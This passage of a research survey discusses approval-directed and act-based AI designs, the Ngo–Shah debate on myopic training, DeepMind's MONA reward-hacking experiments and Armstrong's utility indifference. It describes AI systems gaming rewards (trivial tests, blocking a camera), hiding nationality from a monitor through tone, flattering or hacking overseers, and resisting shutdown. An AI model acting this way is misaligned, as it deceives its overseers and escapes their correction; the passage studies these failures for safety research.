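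It may still affect Hugh's rating, since Hugh can approve of a small action today because of what he thinks it will lead to in fifty years. A comment titled *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move its neural network ranks highest before any search. Its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose after searching through many continuations. Arthur acts on Hugh's short-term preferences on reflection, so each decision concerns only the next action but can draw on extensive thought about later ones.

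Arthur may have to forecast the distant future himself to predict Hugh's rating, as Yudkowsky noted in the discussion below Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. The design limits what Arthur optimises for, but not what he thinks about or what his actions eventually cause. If Hugh would approve, on reflection, of Arthur gathering money and computers for a long project, Arthur will gather them. Protection against power-seeking depends on Hugh recognising it and rating it low.

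Relying on Hugh's judgement also limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so the weaker judge sets the limit. In chess, for example, Arthur makes moves that Hugh would think are good, which may not actually be good. Extra time and smaller decisions raise this limit, and Christiano hoped to keep raising it by improving Hugh and Arthur together. Arthur could advise Hugh while he rates actions, help him define a better overseer, or become the overseer of a more powerful successor. This works only if each overseer approves of the next one and can tell real improvements from false ones.

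### Learning the ratings from examples

Asking the question in English works only if the machine shares human concepts. At the opposite extreme, Christiano considered a machine that understands only precise mathematical statements. Someone would then have to define Hugh's approval as an algorithm. He was less comfortable with a third case, a machine that learns only from labelled examples, but it is the closest of the three to how developers now build AI.

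In this version, approval[T](a) stands for the rating of action a at time T. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of these ratings and of his own observations, and repeats a cycle:

1. At time T, he takes the action a with the highest expected approval[T](a).
2. The clock moves on one step, and he records what his sensors show.
3. Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any time, including actions that Arthur did not take.
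4. Arthur updates his model.

If Arthur is clever enough, he will eventually learn that approval[T](a) refers to whatever number Hugh later types in. This looks dangerous because AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward maximiser, would have reason in Arthur's place to seize control of the person or keyboard that supplies the reward. Christiano wrote that Arthur, unlike AIXI, "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments".

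His reason was that an action can affect its own rating in two ways. It determines which of Hugh's ratings applies, and it may also change the ratings themselves. AIXI counts both effects, while Arthur counts only the first. Suppose that flattering Hugh would raise all his ratings by 0.2, but that Hugh always rates honest work 0.1 higher than flattery:

| | Hugh's rating of work | Hugh's rating of flattery |
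|---|---|---|
| If Arthur works | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| If Arthur flatters Hugh | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A reward maximiser compares the reward it would get for working, 0.6, with the reward for flattery, 0.7, and flatters Hugh, even if it cares about only one step of reward. Arthur instead compares the two ratings within a row. Work has the higher rating in both rows, so he works even if he doesn't know which row is true. This comparison requires Hugh to be able to rate actions that Arthur did not take.

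The argument is weaker when an action would reverse the order of Hugh's ratings. Say that Arthur could hack Hugh's mind. Hugh as he is now would rate work at 0.6 and hacking at 0, but a hacked Hugh would rate work at 0 and hacking at 1. If Arthur thinks he will hack Hugh with probability p, the expected ratings are:

- work: 0.6(1 − p)
- hacking: p

Hacking has the higher rating when p is above 0.375. Arthur therefore has reason to behave well if Arthur expects to, and reason to hack Hugh if Arthur expects to do that. Christiano acknowledged that Arthur's choices depend on such self-predictions. His claim was a little too strong, since the rule removes AIXI's standing incentive to manipulate Hugh but still allows a self-fulfilling one. One remedy is to define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action never happened. Only the first pair of numbers then counts, so working always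 has the higher rating.

An outsider could exploit the same loop. Hugh can enter ratings for past actions, so anyone who takes over his keyboard can too. If Arthur expects an intruder to give a high rating to letting the intruder in, he may open the door. Christiano thought this version was much better than AIXI and worth improving, but he would not have used it where the stakes were high.

### The bridge and the rating scale

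Arthur's behaviour also depends on how Hugh assigns ratings. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the action that is actually best and 0 to every other action, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving and 0.01 for waiting. He drives, because the expected rating depends only on how likely each action is to be best, not on how bad a collapse would be.

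Christiano suggested that Hugh judge the action by what Arthur knew when he took it. If a collapse would be far worse than a delay, someone facing a 1% risk of collapse should not cross. Hugh then rates waiting 1 and driving 0, even if he knows that the bridge would hold. Arthur gets a high rating for driving only if he has found out that the bridge is safe.

Hugh could also rate by results but base each rating on how good or bad the result is, giving a very low rating for driving into a collapse and only a small penalty for needless caution. The table compares this with the original rule. The figure of 0.999 is illustrative.

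| Rule | Action | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action, 0 otherwise | Drive | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Wait | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Small penalty for needless caution | Drive | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Wait | 0.999 | 1 | 0.99901 |

Arthur now waits, but the penalty for needless waiting has to be very small. If Hugh rated needless waiting 0.95, the expected rating for waiting would be 0.9505 and Arthur would drive. Arthur waits only if the penalty for needless waiting is less than 1/99 of the penalty for a collapse. For a one-in-a-million risk, the ratio would have to be about one in a million, and Arthur could hardly predict anyone's ratings that precisely. Hugh can avoid this problem by judging the decision on what Arthur knew, but then he has to understand what Arthur was thinking. Christiano recommended that Hugh use both approaches.

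### Graceful failure and lock-in

Christiano expected an approval-directed agent to "fail gracefully", meaning that a small mistake in its setup would do little harm. He imagined Hugh feeling apathetic and rating actions superficially. A goal-directed agent with a flawed version of Hugh's values would pursue it energetically and have reason to hide the flaw. Arthur would just do careless work, and Hugh would soon notice unless he had approved of actions that concealed the problem. Similarly, if Arthur turned out to be smarter than Hugh expected, Arthur would be unable to use all his intelligence to make excellent plans, but people could correct that by trial and error.

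The apathetic Hugh is a favourable example because his mistakes do not push Arthur in any particular direction. If Hugh consistently underrated some danger, Arthur would consistently run into it. Arthur still would not resist correction, provided that Hugh would approve of Arthur being corrected. This is the more important half of Christiano's claim.

His other main argument was that approval-directed agents avoid lock-in. An AI with the wrong goal may never correct the mistake, because by the standard of that goal there is nothing to correct. A faulty rule for handling tiny probabilities or infinite values can persist in the same way. Shulman's objection to Omohundro's time limit relied on a rule of this kind. An approval-directed agent does not commit to any such rule. If following one led to an absurd action, Hugh would notice and give the action a low rating.

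Christiano applied the same reasoning to shutdown. Suppose people have told an agent to switch off, but it believes it could serve them better by staying on. The agent switches off if Hugh would rate that higher than staying on. Hugh could make an exception for an emergency, but he would judge whether the agent had good enough evidence of one.

Arthur can also change his own reasoning, his way of making decisions and even his overseer, if Hugh would approve. So Arthur remains approval-directed only as long as Hugh wants him to. Christiano saw this as an advantage, and it does help with correcting mistakes. But Hugh could mistakenly approve of turning Arthur into an ordinary goal-directed agent, and that mistake might be permanent.

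### Actions that fool Hugh

A search for the action with the highest rating is also a search for mistakes in the ratings. Suppose Arthur considers a million actions and Hugh would wildly overrate one in every 100,000. If Hugh would rate any of those ten bad actions above all the good ones, Arthur will take a bad one. A more powerful search makes this worse, because it can find rarer mistakes. Yudkowsky expected an approval-directed agent to seek out exactly those proposals that would kill people but that they would approve by mistake.

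The danger is greater if developers train the system on real ratings, because a system that aims for high ratings has an incentive to influence the person who gives them. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano noted that this incentive applies only to actions the system shows to a person, not those it simply carries out. But the system would optimise what it shows, so merely looking at a proposed action could distort the person's judgement. He reported that some researchers considered this a deal-breaker.

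Christiano responded by proposing that Arthur's reasoning be approval-directed as well. Arthur would choose each step of his reasoning, such as which option to examine next, because Hugh would approve of that step. Hugh would not approve of a search for arguments that trick him, so Arthur would not search for them and would probably never find the action that exploits Hugh's mistake. Arthur would then no longer maximise Hugh's approval of the final action, and Christiano thought the result might suit Hugh better for that reason.

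This helps because a small step leaves less room for deception, and because the imagined Hugh can spend hours on each one. The danger therefore also depends on what counts as a single step. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, Issa Rice observed that Christiano sometimes treated something as broad as "help me stay in control" as one action. A step that broad could contain a whole plan for deceiving Hugh. With narrow steps, Arthur could deceive him only through a series of steps that each look acceptable. Such series are presumably rarer, but the proposal doesn't rule them out.

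Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, builds on a 2018 discussion by the researcher Abram Demski to separate two kinds of manipulation more clearly. An agent that seeks a good evaluation from a person later on has reason to brainwash that person. If the agent instead evaluates its plans by the person's present judgement, the plan to brainwash them scores badly because they dislike it now. This deals with manipulation the person would recognise in advance, but it does not help with a plan whose danger they would overlook.

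Byrnes takes two further problems from Demski. The agent can't consult a real person about billions of plans, so it needs a learned model of Hugh, which may be wrong about him. The model is also limited to what Hugh knows. If the agent is inventing a new technology and considers a plan that relies on physics Hugh has never heard of, his predicted opinion won't help it judge the plan.

Byrnes did not think Christiano's own methods would solve these problems, but he found something similar to approval-direction in human pride. In his example, Alex greatly admires an honest friend. Alex could win the friend's praise by pretending to be honest too, but the idea appals him as soon as he considers it, because he imagines what his friend would think of it. Byrnes argued that general intelligence is therefore compatible with this kind of motivation. He did not claim to know how to build it into a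 machine, and he accepted that other motives could still lead Alex to deceive his friend.

### Goals inside the predictor

Predicting a person's considered opinion is difficult and may require Arthur to plan. He might, for example, run a calculation because he believes it will improve his prediction. He would then have a goal after all, to predict Hugh well, and the power-seeking argument could apply to that goal because more computing power helps with almost any prediction.

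Christiano again answered that Arthur could choose the calculation because Hugh would approve of it. This seems to lead to an infinite regress, since working out whether Hugh would approve takes further calculations. He replied that the regress stops at the level of machine instructions, as it does in any program, including a goal-directed one. A computer moves a number from one register to another because that is the next instruction. Above that level, Arthur could follow simple habits that people had chosen or trained because they lead to approved results.

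To show that the idea was practical, he described a function he had recently written to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. It used a simple rule and worked only moderately well. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method to use and trained a model to predict his labels. The model could then have chosen a method, or requested more examples from him when its prediction was uncertain.

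A year later he considered what would happen if the internal steps did serve a goal. He wrote V(a) for how good Hugh would consider action a on reflection. A designer could choose every internal step to raise V(a) for the final action, or could give each kind of step its own rating function. He preferred separate ratings but did not see much danger in the simpler arrangement, because the internal goal lasts for only one decision, which he thought left few opportunities for irreversible harm. The main exception he could think of was extortion. Someone might run many copies of Arthur's memory-management program in settings that reward it for forgetting, and so cause the real one to forget a critical fact. He did not take this possibility very seriously.

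His argument is convincing if the decision is short and the calculation has no contact with the outside world. It is much less convincing if Arthur can run new programs or use the internet while deciding. Tallinn had raised the same worry about Karnofsky's `predict` function. In both designs, safety then depends on isolating the calculation as well as on how the system chooses its final action.

Christiano considered this the most important question for further research, and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. In 2014 he doubted that a search that tests candidate programs only by their behaviour could produce an approval-directed agent. Such a search gives no control over how the winning program works inside, and a program that earns approval in the tests may act differently afterwards. He later decided that this kind of search could probably succeed. The change matters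 because developers train modern neural networks in much the same way, without choosing the internal steps. They would need a training method that makes those steps approval-directed, and Christiano went on to study training by approval of single steps.

### The wrong overseer

All of this assumes that Arthur predicts the right person's judgement. If Hugh makes a mistake in defining the overseer, Arthur may follow the judgement of someone or something else. If this wrong overseer is intelligent, it would know that Hugh will correct the error once he notices it. It would then give high ratings to actions that look reasonable to Hugh, and Arthur would deceive Hugh on its behalf.

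Christiano thought this unlikely, because a failed description of Hugh is much more likely to describe nothing coherent than to describe another intelligence as capable as Hugh. If it described nothing coherent, Arthur would do nothing useful. Christiano listed exceptions, mostly for the version that learns from examples. One was the intruder at the keyboard. Another was that Arthur might come to believe he is in a simulation run by someone who wants to influence him. A third was that the simplest explanation of Hugh's past ratings might be a program that imitates them to gain influence over Arthur.

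Even if Hugh is the right overseer, his priorities might change after enough thought, or he might become convinced that he is living in a simulation and stop caring about the real world. Christiano proposed keeping the imagined conditions ordinary, such as a few hours at a desk on a normal day, and moving to more powerful overseers gradually.

A few hours at a desk is a sensible precaution, but it gives up much of the extra thinking time that was supposed to raise the limit on Arthur's abilities. The reply about failed descriptions also becomes weaker as the overseer improves. An early overseer is an ordinary person, but a later one may be a group of people and several AI systems, and a slightly wrong description of that group could easily fit a different capable group.

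### Act-based agents

In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano placed approval-direction in a wider family he called "act-based agents", a name he credited to Yudkowsky. The family also includes imitation learners, which take the action the user would tell them to take, and narrow value learners, which take the action the user would prefer. All of them follow the user's short-term preferences about what to do next.

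He argued that such agents should tolerate large errors, because even a very vague understanding of people is enough to guess that a user would not approve of being killed, would not order it and would not prefer it. He pictured the right interpretation of human preferences at the centre of a large crater. Designers only have to start the agent somewhere inside the crater, because it will then ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which will gradually lead it to the centre.

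He also acknowledged that these agents have only as much foresight as their users. Users would therefore have to keep up with their machines, with help from other act-based agents and from experts they trust. But a person could take a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds. He meant the arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable, when people would have better ideas.

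Christiano reported in a comment below the essay that Yudkowsky disagreed about the crater. Yudkowsky argued that a system that learns to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but get the details of "utility" slightly wrong. This rule could fit everything the system has seen people do. In a new situation, though, the action that maximises its version of utility might kill the user, and the system would predict that the user approves. Christiano was unconvinced, because a person would find this prediction comically bad, and he thought a capable system would at least notice that it was uncertain.

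Ryan Carey, another commenter, pointed out that the crater argument works best for actions like those people ordinarily take. A system that picks a typical action from that range will probably do something acceptable even if its model is a little wrong, but one that searches for the best action according to its model can end up far outside the range, where small errors in the model may be catastrophic. The crater argument therefore supports imitation learners better than approval-directed agents, because imitation learners stay closer to ordinary behaviour.

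Christiano and Yudkowsky continued their dispute in the discussion below *Task-directed AGI*. Christiano imagined a machine that is safe because it regularly consults people. He then replaced it with a version that consults them only occasionally and otherwise acts on a prediction of what they would say, which he called counterfactual oversight. He claimed that if the people behave sensibly, the new version can fail catastrophically only if the original would have failed too or if the new version makes an obviously and badly wrong prediction.

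Yudkowsky (2015) replied that a prediction can be obviously wrong to a person and still be reasonable for a machine. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls, but the AI again predicts that the person will say "red", which seems to the person like a stupid mistake. The barrels stand for basic human values and assumptions that cannot be worked out from one another. If a new situation depends on one that has never come up, the AI may be unable to tell from past ratings that its prediction is wrong.

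He also described errors that add up. Suppose a person would raise an important objection about once in every 100 rounds of instructions. A system that always predicts the most likely response will be right 99% of the time, but it will leave out the objection in every round. An approval-directed agent has some protection because it uses expected ratings. A 1% chance of a furious objection can lower the expected rating enough to stop it, as the 1% chance of a collapse does at the bridge. Christiano similarly expected that a system could learn to recognise most instructions with a 1% chance of provoking a strong objection. This protects only against objections that the system can recognise as possible, so it would not help with the tenth barrel.

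Christiano thought much of the disagreement was an empirical question about which human judgements are hard to learn. In another Arbital discussion, Yudkowsky answered that experiments might not settle it in time. If a simple system learned badly, Christiano could say that a more capable one would do better, and if it learned perfectly, Yudkowsky could say that the test cases were too much like the training cases. Yudkowsky worried that the first test to include a truly new situation might be one in which a mistake is fatal.

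## Approval of single steps as a training method, 2015–2026

Christiano's 2014 essay described how an approval-directed agent would choose its actions but left open how to build one. In a note he added to the essay no later than 2016, he took back his doubt about black-box search, which selects programs only by their behaviour. He now thought that either this kind of search or gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, could probably produce approval-directed agents. His main priority was to make this work or to find out exactly what prevented it.

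Christiano's later essay on Arbital gives one reason for this optimism. A rater has to know only what the AI knows, so real people can do the rating with help from AI systems, and their ratings can be used as training data. Approval is then a score that somebody gave rather than a guess about what an imagined Hugh would say. But real people have less time than an imaginary one. Christiano had in mind exchanges of perhaps a week between people and existing AI systems, and he called it a big open question whether these would leave the people well enough informed.

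### Paying for one action at a time

Christiano's essay *Concrete approval-directed agents* sets out a training scheme that he thought programmers could already write, though it would not yet perform well. It uses two learning systems, A and B, and a human operator. Whenever the agent has to act, it goes through these steps:

1. A proposes an action. In 99% of cases the agent carries it out and moves on.
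2. In the other 1%, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B does not, the agent carries out the action and B receives 0.
3. If B challenges, the operator examines the proposal, with help from as many other approval-directed agents as necessary. These helpers are more cautious, because B gets a chance to challenge every action they propose.
4. The operator gives A a payoff of +1 for a good proposal or −1 for a bad one, and gives B +1 if the challenge was appropriate or −1 if it was not.
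5. The agent drops the proposal without acting on it and asks A for another.

If B thinks the operator will agree with a challenge with probability p, its expected payoff for challenging is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The payoff for staying silent is 0, so B learns to challenge whenever the operator is more likely than not to agree. A learns only from proposals that the operator scores. Other rounds are left out of its labelled training data rather than counted as zeros, so A gains nothing by getting a bad proposal past B.

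Neither payoff depends on later steps. If A did something today that made the operator more generous next week, the higher scores would count towards next week's proposals and not towards that action, so training would not reinforce it. The agent also never carries out a proposal that the operator has scored, so the score can only reflect what the operator expects the proposal to lead to.

The scheme saves a great deal of human work, because out of 10,000 actions, B sees about 100 and the operator sees only the ones that B challenges. The other 9,900 go ahead unchecked. The scheme can teach A to avoid mistakes that people survive and notice, but it is a poor defence against a single disastrous action, which would have a 99% chance of going unchecked.

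Christiano's proposal depended on three hopes: that AI systems could explain their choices nearly as well as they make them, that an operator with AI helpers could judge those explanations as if the operator were as smart as the helpers, and that A could not learn to win approval by attacking the evaluation itself. The first hope was doubtful even for simple machines, because it is much easier to train a drone by how well it flies than to build one that can explain to a person why a particular motor movement was right.

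He also worried about attacks on the evaluation. B might expose a lie, but it can't help if A's proposal threatens the operator, or compromises the operator's computer and makes it register approval without consulting B. An earlier version of the scheme used a "watchdog", a slightly less intelligent program that filtered everything A and B wrote before the operator saw it. Christiano dropped it when he realised that A and B might implicitly communicate with the watchdog, so its limited intelligence guaranteed nothing. He said this might be a bad omen.

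### Long-term effects in a one-step reward

An agent that learns from one action at a time must still take some actions whose benefits come much later. Christiano addressed this problem in his work on reward engineering, the design of rewards that lead to the behaviour people want. His example was an agent that helps with basic science today because the science may eventually improve cancer treatment. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't teach this by waiting for the results, because nobody can run 40-year training episodes. The only real solution Christiano saw was to include the overseer's forecast in the reward. The overseer predicts what the action will lead to, judges how good that would be, and immediately gives the agent a single number.

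The learner keeps its short horizon and can foresee no more than its overseer can, as was true of Arthur. Christiano hoped to raise that limit by treating good reasoning as a short-term task. People can judge whether one step of reasoning is sound, and a system trained on those judgements could reason for longer than any person.

Forecasts of an action's long-term effects are very noisy. To find out whether Alice should drink a cup of coffee, an overseer could estimate how happy she would be in a year with and without it, then subtract. The errors in the two estimates would be much larger than any effect of the coffee. Christiano suggested asking the overseer directly how much better one action is than the other. Two agents would each propose an action, and if the overseer preferred one by some amount C, the agent that proposed it would receive C and the other would receive −C. An agent that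 always does well in this game at least avoids actions that are clearly worse than an alternative it could have thought of.

Christiano allowed the overseer to watch the short-term results of an action before scoring it, which *Concrete approval-directed agents* does not. This makes the action's consequences easier to forecast, but it also lets the agent influence what the overseer sees. His main defence was that the overseer could inspect an action before anyone carried it out, and could be smarter than the agent and see some of its thinking. One critic replied that an attack need not start with the agent planning one. A line of reasoning about something unrelated might trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement and earn a very high score. Training would then strengthen that reasoning, and an overseer looking for hostile plans would find none.

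### Whether the overseer brings the incentive back

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that this kind of myopic training had no clear safety benefit and made AI harder to develop, because someone has to know beforehand which actions will turn out well. Developers can train a Go program by rewarding it for winning, and the program learns which moves helped. If they had to approve each move instead, they would need to understand its advantages in advance. Ngo thought this requirement would have delayed AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program, by years or decades.

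The trouble on the safety side shows up in the earlier example of a system that can earn 1 per step for its task, or spend five steps gaining control and then earn 3 per step. Say that 100 steps remain, and that the overseer rates each action by the largest total reward that could follow from it:

- start gaining control now: 3 × 95 = 285
- do the task for one step, then gain control: 1 + 3 × 94 = 283

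A learner that maximizes only its next rating will still start gaining control if its overseer looks ahead and gives high ratings to steps that gain control. The short horizon removes the incentive to gain control for the sake of later ratings, but the overseer's foresight restores an incentive through the immediate rating.

Ngo showed that the two kinds of training can always be converted into each other in this way. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows, then an ordinary long-horizon learner will favour the same actions if its reward is

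R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

With γ at 1, the reward for starting to gain control is 285 − 285 = 0, and the reward for doing the task is 283 − 282 = 1. These are the rewards the example began with.

The conversion is correct, but it does not determine how an overseer should rate each step. Someone who sees the system begin to seize control can rate that step 0. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made this the main point of his reply. He argued that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophe the best strategy, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely to, because people would have to approve of the catastrophic steps. He mentioned a racing game in which an automated reward had taught a boat to go round in circles. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling. Ngo answered that a person giving ordinary rewards could also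 penalise circling or power-seeking if they noticed it. Shah partly agreed, but thought that people are better at judging actions than at designing rewards.

In Ngo's harder case, the overseer does not notice the manipulation. A system writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to work propaganda for AI into it. To judge whether the first paragraph is the start of a bestseller, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, the overseer in effect reads the propaganda, is swayed by it, and rates the first paragraph a little higher. If the prediction is too vague for that, Ngo thought it would also be too vague for other work that depends on detail, such as choosing the right bolts for a rocket months before assembly.

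Alex Turner doubted that this would lead to power-seeking, because many separate ratings would all have to point towards the same dangerous plan. Ngo replied that the ratings are not separate if the overseer bases them all on the same expected result.

They also discussed a compromise in which the overseer watches a whole run before rating each action. Shah pointed out that this would give the overseer as much information as in ordinary training. Ngo objected that it would also bring back the incentive for long manipulative plans. If a series of actions ends by fooling the overseer, the overseer will approve of all of them in hindsight.

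By the end of their discussion, Shah and Ngo agreed that they differed mainly on whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah expected overseers with AI assistance to be more capable than the agents they trained, and so able to recognise good steps. Ngo expected useful agents to need an overseer who thinks about outcomes. Both accepted that myopic training might still produce a system that plans far ahead.

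### The MONA experiments

Google DeepMind published a direct test in January 2025, with Shah as senior author. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) name Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar target that they set out to formalise and try out, and they thank Ngo for conversations about how myopia fails. They study reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. They concentrate on hacks that take several steps, where an early step earns little by itself but sets up a later one.

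MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The table shows what each kind of training teaches a system to maximise when it acts at step t of an episode that ends at step T. Here r is the reward from the environment.

| Training | Quantity the action at step t should maximise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | expected r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)·r(T) |
| Myopic | r(t) |
| MONA | r(t) + approval(t) |

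The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. It may come from a person, a hand-written rule or another AI model, but it must not depend on seeing what the action led to. The training program splits each recorded run into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward, and updates the network as usual.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained like this has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards. It still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is. They also prove that if the approval equals the highest total reward that could follow, MONA finds the same best strategy as ordinary training. They offer this as evidence that MONA can be useful, but it is also Ngo's point, because when the environment's reward is flawed, the strategy that earns the most reward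 may be a hack.

Two of the experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on tasks with two steps. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how well they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was repeating one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. This earned slightly more reward than sorting, because each character of code reduced the reward by 0.002 and leaving out the sort saved eight characters. Under MONA, the model used Python's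 sorting function. Its measured reward was lower than under ordinary training, but it did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

MONA's reward did not favour varied tests either, so their variety presumably came from the original model, and MONA just did not remove it. The setup was also somewhat artificial, because Gemini was already good at such problems and the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Without that prompt, ordinary training still led to hacking, while the model trained with MONA neither hacked nor learned anything new.

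In the loan task, the model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented, biased data, the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, but it matched the applicants' finances only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

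MONA scored roughly 0.4 and ordinary training scored higher, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both. The model under ordinary training had learned to convey nationality through tone. For one applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, its summary described the debt position favourably when the applicant was Welsh, but warned that very little disposable income was left when the applicant was English and all other details were the same. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the score under ordinary training fell sharply, while the score under MONA hardly changed.

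In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone. This suggests that the monitor had not taught the model to hide its reasoning. The researchers think that Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, and that this tendency shaped which strategies it tried.

The remaining experiment, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer plans. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid has to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box earns 1 and each step costs 0.01. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in. Since an episode lasts at most 50 steps, the delay can never cost more than 0.5, and the second box is always worth it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates for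 neural-network agents from data that DeepMind released:

| | Blocked the camera and hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

To test whether MONA had succeeded only because the agent never came across the hack, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training with an agent that always hacked. It unlearned the hack and took about as long to learn the intended behaviour as an agent starting from scratch. This is the best evidence in the paper that MONA changes what training rewards, rather than merely keeping the agent from trying the hack.

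### Approval that depends on results

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from an ideal source, the calculated value of a strategy that pushes in exactly one box. When the researchers added random noise to this approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. An intermediate horizon could still give good performance without hacking, but with too long a horizon the agent hacked again. In a variant where the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons stayed safe. Similarly, in the example of gaining control, the safe episode length depended on how long it took to gain control. Designers of a real system would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess low.

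The loan task also tested the compromise that Shah and Ngo had discussed. The researchers passed the summary to a fixed copy of the model, let that copy decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval, instead of asking for an opinion of the summary. Training was still myopic, but the hack returned. The model learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to use nationality without any mention of it. So Ngo was right that approval based on observed results can undo the protection, and watching short-term results before scoring, which Christiano permitted, looks riskier than it did.

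The result doesn't show that all foresight has this effect. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish between approving an action because the overseer can see why it would help and approving it because of a forecast of the final reward. They recommend that overseers usually predict how useful an action will be without seeing what the agent does next. If the overseer consults a prediction market instead, traders may spot the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hack without knowing about it. In the extreme case, if an overseer plays out the whole episode and makes the same calculation as ordinary training, the approval has the same effect as ordinary training.

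This answers part of Ngo's objection. An overseer's foresight restores the dangerous incentive to the extent that the overseer approves any step expected to lead to reward, but not if the overseer approves only steps in plans they understand and like. The drawback is the one Ngo named. Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and the researchers accept that MONA would have had great difficulty learning it.

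### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the model could have written code that recognises each expected test and returns the stored answer. A chatbot can also flatter its user in a single reply. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system. The MONA team later noted that ordinary training on human ratings of individual chatbot replies is already close to their method. Such training can still produce flattery, which is consistent with this limitation.

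A shorter horizon does not guarantee better behaviour either. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with a total of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. A myopic agent could also stumble on the start of a long hack because that step happened to earn a high reward. They think this is much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, but it means they cannot prove that myopic training excludes any particular class of hack. They also warn that a model may have goals that its reward never encouraged. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

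One reader asked why developers would not just let the overseer AI choose the actions for a simple task such as booking a restaurant. The method is worth using only if checking a proposal is easier than coming up with it. Farquhar and colleagues provide some theoretical support for this. They prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each point on, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it can improve on each of the expert's choices.

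Heath began to test approval that is learned, as it would have to be outside a toy world. He trained one model to predict whether an action was part of intended behaviour and another to predict whether it was part of hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. He attributes the low rate to too little training, since the run had 1,536 steps and the original experiments had about a million.

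An agent that usually fails at its task has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking in that run is weak evidence of safety. Heath's overseer also learned from examples labelled as hacking, so his experiment does not test MONA's main attraction, which is that it should work even when the overseer can't recognise a hack.

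## Counterfactual oracles, 2016–2018

Training by approval removes the reward for multi-step plans, but the system still gains by making its current output look better than it is. The counterfactual oracle, designed by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, removes that incentive too. It earns reward only for answers that nobody reads, so it can't raise its reward by influencing a reader.

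### From explosives to oracles

Armstrong came to the design through an older problem, which he described in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined an AI with unknown motives and a person ready to destroy it with a detonator if it turned against people. A capable AI would first take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted to remove its reason for doing so without having to understand everything else it valued.

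His method makes the explosives depend on a random event, such as a quantum measurement, which almost always lets them go off. For each possible history up to the measurement, a filter on the AI's utility function compares the average utility of the worlds where the measurement sets off the explosives with that of the worlds where it does not. It then adds the difference to every world with an explosion:

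new utility = original utility − average with explosion + average without explosion

If the AI originally expects a utility of 2 from being blown up and 10 from surviving, adding 8 to its utility in every world with an explosion makes the two averages equal, so it no longer gains anything by disarming the explosives. If it rebels, it will probably leave them alone, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail, and people can then use them to destroy it.

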